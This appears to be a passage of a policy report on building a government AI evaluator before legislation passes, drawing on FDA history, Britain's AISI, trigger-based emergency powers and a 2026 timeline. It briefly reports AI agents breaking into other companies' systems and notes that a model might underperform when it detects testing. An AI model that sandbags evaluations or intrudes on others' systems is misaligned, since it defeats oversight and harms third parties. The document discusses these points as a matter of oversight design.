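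None of these bills is close to becoming law, and any that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. If the SAFE AI Act passed in the middle of 2027, most of its measures would begin around the end of 2028. If six developers each released four models a year, they would release 36 during that 18-month wait. The commerce secretary could halt any of them almost from the start, but would not yet have the embedded evaluators whose findings should inform such an order. Until then, the secretary would depend on whatever the existing centre could learn by agreement with the companies.

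## Setting the body up before it is needed

A government can hire researchers, negotiate access and build tests before any of these bills passes. Whether it should spend money on this now depends on how long the work takes and how much warning the government would get of a dangerous model.

### The argument for an early start

The case for early groundwork has four premises:

1. An evaluator needs experts, developers' trust and reliable tests, and each takes many months to build.
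2. A dangerous model could arrive with less warning than that.
3. After a disaster, legislators act quickly and use whatever bills, agencies and powers are already at hand.
4. Preparing costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

Trust between developers and evaluators seems to take longest to build. METR's team began testing unreleased models in 2022, but nobody carried out an embedded assessment at a frontier developer until March 2026, though some of that gap may reflect a lack of demand. Methods also take time to develop. Nobody yet knows how to do an AAL-3 audit, and Brundage and colleagues want companies and auditors to pilot the two highest assurance levels early so that they are available when needed.

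The premise about warning is the least certain. Capabilities mostly improve along trends that evaluators can follow, so a well-informed government might see a dangerous model coming a year ahead. But politicians may not believe the forecast. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an administration that dismissed national-security worries about AI for months, until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The same administration was making Anthropic withdraw models about two months later, so officials who had ignored the trend had only those two months of warning.

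The body of 65 staff described earlier would cost about $52 million a year, so starting two years too soon would waste $104 million at most. Spending that much is worthwhile if being ready reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by slightly more than one percentage point. Nobody can measure that reduction, but the sum is small enough that the case for starting early doesn't depend on extreme estimates of the danger.

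### Two drug disasters

The FDA gained its powers only after tragedies, as Tutt observes, but the details suggest that preparation also played a part.

In 1937 the American company S. E. Massengill sold a liquid version of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA already had inspectors and chemists around the country, and they tracked down most of what remained. But the agency had no power to seize a drug just for being unsafe, so it had to accuse the company of mislabelling, on the grounds that "elixir" implied the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

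A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Congress passed a version of it in June 1938, eight months after the first deaths, with a new requirement that companies submit an application to the FDA with evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had helped investigate the elixir as a student, joined the FDA in August 1960. In September the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate. Each time Merrell sent more, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She still had not approved the application 14 months later, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects and its maker withdrew it there.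 Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where Merrell had legally given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for experimental use in patients.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting a bill about drug prices and proof that drugs work, and the thalidomide disaster prompted Congress to change the law again in October 1962 by passing a version of it. The best-known new requirement was therefore evidence of effectiveness, although the problem with thalidomide was safety. The law also ended automatic approval and tightened the rules on experimental use, and both changes did address what had gone wrong.

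Both episodes support the premise that legislators use what is already available. Kelsey's case also shows how much one expert can do with a weak power if she is already in the job. If the FDA had started looking for a reviewer only when the news arrived from Germany, Americans would already have been taking thalidomide for a year.

Kelsey could wait for evidence of harm because people in other countries were already taking thalidomide. An AI evaluator that delays a release can't count on seeing harm abroad first, because developers usually release a frontier model in many countries at once. It would have to find the problem in its own tests, so the quality of those tests would matter more than it did in 1960.

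### Britain's first thirteen months

The British taskforce that became AISI is the best-documented case of a government building an AI evaluator from almost nothing.

| Milestone | Date | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of £100 million | 24 April 2023 | 0 |
| Chair starts work | June 2023 | 2 |
| First research team in place | By 7 September 2023 | 4½ |
| Companies agree to government testing | Early November 2023 | 6 |
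| First tests of unreleased models begin | By 5 February 2024 | 9½ |
| First account of methods | 9 February 2024 | 9½ |
| First published results | 20 May 2024 | 13 |

When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair, the department had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined frontier experience, up from Rajkumar's three. Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years by the end of October. It then grew more slowly, to 168 years in January, according to Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute*, which also reported 23 technical researchers in early February and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

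It took the well-funded team longer, 13 months, to produce anything the public could use. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced results from tests in April 2024 on five models that were already publicly available. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) notes that the institute identified the models by colour instead of name, so readers couldn't tell which companies had done badly. By the time it published these results, the institute had also tested at least one unreleased model, but it did not publish what it found.

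Few new bodies will have Britain's advantages. The prime minister backed the taskforce, a senior Downing Street official ran it, and a November summit set a deadline. The leading companies had promised access to their models before the team existed. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the taskforce still found persuading top researchers to join government its hardest task. The American institute, announced in November 2023, also took about a year to publish its first evaluation, so a year from announcement to first result is a reasonable estimate for a government that tries hard.

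### What could go wrong with an early start

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the main difficulty in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows yet which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. An early AI rule may therefore address the wrong danger. For example, tests of what a chatbot tells its users would have missed agents that attack other companies' computers during an internal experiment.

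Waiting doesn't solve this, because late rules tend to address the most recent scare. Executive Order 14409, for example, followed a model that was unusually good at hacking, and covers only models with that ability. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. That is a reason against writing detailed rules early, but not against setting up a team of researchers, which can change what it works on.

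The British taskforce did this. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) describes its original job as developing safe and reliable models to rival ChatGPT. By September, its mission was to test other people's models. In May 2024, its successor was preparing for agents that could carry out parts of a cybercrime, long before such agents were a practical problem. If Parliament had written the April 2023 mission into law, changing it might have required a new Act.

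A young evaluator is also easy to influence. It has no reputation, it needs the developers' cooperation, and its first staff may come from those companies or hope to join them. Starting early gives developers more time to shape its methods, and an evaluator that has accommodated them for years will find it hard to become strict. Publishing the terms of every access agreement from the beginning would help outsiders notice such influence.

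An official body may also give people false comfort, because they may assume that its existence means somebody is keeping them safe. The AI Safety Institute tried to prevent this by stating that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. Nguyen and colleagues likewise want a new body to say that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Such statements are worth making, but politicians can ignore them. Britain has had a respected institute for three years and still has no law requiring developers to cooperate with it. The institute's success may have made such a law seem less urgent.

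A frontier evaluator is unlikely to lose experts for lack of work, because there are always new models to test. The first departures from the British team had other causes. David Krueger went back to academic work after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce had announced as a research director in October 2023, had moved to a looser arrangement by February. An early body still needs to plan for departures, mostly because its first recruits will often be on loan from elsewhere.

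These objections are much stronger against imposing rules early than against building capacity early. Capacity means people, tests, computers and agreements. If the danger turns out to be different from what was expected, the evaluator can adapt most of these, and if there is no danger, a government can close the body. Rules, by contrast, bind companies, give some groups a reason to defend them and take years to amend. In the EU, rules got ahead of capacity. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and had begun recruiting an enforcement team only the month before.

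Even a capable evaluation team needs someone with the power to act when it finds something alarming, and a legislature may take years to grant that power.

### Powers that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass a power now that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. AI policy researchers call promises of this form "if-then commitments". Several developers use them in their own safety frameworks, which require the company to have particular safeguards in place if a model has a particular capability. A law can bind a government in the same way. Legislators who doubt that AI will become dangerous would give up little by voting for such a law, since they expect the power never to take effect.

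The trigger could be a refusal, a capability or an incident. A law might give officials the right to demand a model if its developer has refused testing for 14 days. It might allow a two-week hold on a release if the model exceeds a published threshold in a hacking test, or compel a company to hand over records once its AI agents have broken into someone else's system. Each of these events is visible to more than one party and can occur before a disaster.

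Most emergency powers in current bills have vaguer triggers, such as the "imminent catastrophic risk" that Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes in the July bill. That wording covers dangers nobody has thought of, but the commerce secretary would have to decide what it means under pressure, and probably defend that decision in court. A sensible law would have specific triggers for modest powers and a general trigger for a halt.

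A specific trigger is only as reliable as the test it depends on. For example, legislators might consider a model dangerous if it completes a cyber range like AISI's in 30 per cent of attempts, and acceptable if it does so in 10 per cent. The evaluator would run a fixed number of independent attempts, and the power would become available if the model succeeded often enough.

| Trigger | Chance it fires for the dangerous model | Chance it fires for the acceptable model |
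|---|---|---|
| At least 3 successes in 10 attempts | 62% | 7% |
| At least 8 successes in 40 attempts | 94% | 4% |

An evaluator that made only ten attempts, as AISI did with GPT-5.5, would miss the dangerous model more than a third of the time. With 40 attempts, it would miss the model about one time in 18 and raise fewer false alarms. The law should therefore require a minimum number of attempts, or let the evaluator set and publish one. It should not name the test, because models would saturate the test long before Congress replaced it.

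A developer could still train a model to fall just short of the threshold, and a model might underperform if it detects that it is being tested. Officials might also hesitate to announce that a trigger had been met if this would embarrass the government or a favoured company. The law could therefore let the evaluator's head make the announcement and require the minister to respond publicly within a week. The power that the trigger activates should lapse after a fixed period unless renewed, so that one bad result doesn't create a permanent regime.

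### The steps in order

The table is a plan for a government that does not yet have an evaluator. The durations are estimates based mainly on British and American experience, except for the law, whose timing depends on politics.

| Step | Months | What can run in parallel | Sign that it is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 0–2 | Early recruitment | A public document sets out the mandate, who can dismiss the head and what the body must publish |
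| First team | 1–6 | Agreements and facilities | About 15 researchers have run a complete evaluation themselves |
| Standing access agreements | 2–8 | Hiring, facilities and practice | Every major developer has signed, and each has delivered a model within the agreed time |
| Secure facilities | 2–10 | Hiring, agreements and practice | Hired attackers have tried to steal a dummy file and failed |
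| Practice on released models | 4–10 | Agreements and facilities | Two teams test the same model separately and reach similar results |
| Published methods | 9–11 | The end of practice | An outside group has repeated a test from the published description |
| Emergency rehearsal | 11–12 | Nothing that its staff are needed for | The team has gone from first alarm to written advice in 48 hours |
| Dormant powers with triggers | 3–18 | Everything after the charter | A law is in force that names the triggers, the responsible official and the expiry date |
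| Review | 24, then every two years | Normal work | The body has published what it will change or stop doing |

The steps before the review would take 45 months if done one after another, but 18 if they overlap. Everything except the law would take 12. Hiring limits the pace at first, because the body can't practise without researchers. Facilities limit it later, because no developer should hand over an unreleased model to a body that can't protect it.

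Before writing the charter, the government has to decide whether its own staff will do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a market of private assessors. That seems right for the first two years. The government could add private evaluators later, once there is more work than its own team can do.

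The charter should also set the limits on classification that Nguyen and colleagues recommend. They suggest that a small group with security clearances tell evaluators what the intelligence agencies know about threats, so that the evaluators can improve their tests without the agencies writing them. They would also have the charter require the body to keep revising its measurement methods, which partly answers Scherer's worry about experts whose knowledge goes out of date.

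Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can investigate an incident faster if they already have access terms and know the company's systems. They recommend contract templates so that each agreement doesn't have to be written from scratch. The agreements should cover models the company uses only internally. Developers may resist, but a government that buys AI has some leverage even without a new law. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, with stricter requirements for uses in health and defence.

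The team can practice without permission by testing models that anyone can buy, and it can make its mistakes while nothing depends on the results. AISI tested such models in its first published exercise. A new team could start with Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

A rehearsal might begin on a Friday evening with a message that a developer's AI agents have entered another company's computers. By Sunday, the team has to get the records, find out whether the attack is still going on, and advise the official who can order a halt. The first attempt will probably reveal problems such as an expired login or a lawyer nobody can reach. The developer should take part by switching off a test system. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade article about proposals in California and Congress, makes the same point that a law authorising a shutdown is not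 enough, because somebody has to know what evidence justifies one and whether the procedure works.

A non-profit could take all these steps except creating legal powers. It would have to replace the charter with its own published rules, and would probably struggle most to pay for secure facilities.

### Eighteen months of releases

Most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. If Congress had passed the same text on 5 June 2025, those measures would have started on 5 December 2026. Here is a minimum count of what two developers released between those dates, including models that only selected organisations could use.

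| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–November 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| December 2025–May 2026 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | 6 |
| June–early December 2026 | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5 with Fable 5, Mythos 5.1 | 4 |

That makes at least 15 releases, or five a year from each company, without counting Google, Meta or xAI. At that rate, the six developers in the earlier staffing example would have released 45 models over the same period. The models also became able to complete much longer tasks. METR's estimate of the longest rose from under two hours for the best public models in spring 2025 to over 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Officials who spent the 18 months writing standards for the models of June 2025 would have finished with outdated standards.

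The commerce secretary's emergency power would have been in force by June 2026, so the government would not have needed export controls. But it would have had no embedded evaluators to advise on whether to use the emergency power.

The delay isn't unreasonable, since Britain needed 13 months to publish a first result even in very favourable conditions, but it would be a mistake to start hiring only when the Act passed. Most of the steps in the table need no new law, so the existing centre could take them while Congress debates. Congress could also phase in the measures. Five companies already let the centre test their models by agreement, so a legal duty to allow testing could begin on the first day. If embedded evaluators followed after six months, these two developers would make about five releases before the evaluators started, instead of 15.

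### What was ready in summer 2026

The events of that summer tested the argument for preparation, because only some of the people involved had been getting ready for years.

AISI already had staff, tests and working relationships with developers, so it could find weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's models without any new law or emergency funding. METR was partly ready when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It had people who had investigated a developer's internal systems before, and it could send them within weeks. But there was no standing agreement for this kind of incident, so OpenAI could choose which data the investigators received at first. An agreement signed in the spring could have given them an immediate right to all the records.

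California also had the incident-reporting system that Brookings describes. The EU's safety rules already applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until weeks after the break-in.

The American federal response was mostly improvised. The government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, before anyone had finished the testing framework. To do this, officials used export controls, a law meant for a different purpose, much as the FDA had relied on the word "elixir". At the end of July, it was still unclear how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models and whether taking part was really voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). The companies' joint promise to hire auditors came in September, and its deadlines came in December.

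The public can't judge whether the June interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI prevented harm, because the government published no criteria beforehand and no evidence afterwards.

An early start is not enough. The United States' institute was publishing evaluations by the end of 2024, only months behind Britain's, but it had no statute and little money, and a new administration could change its name, purpose and leaders at will. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the renamed centre still had only a few dozen staff, and it lost its new director the same month.
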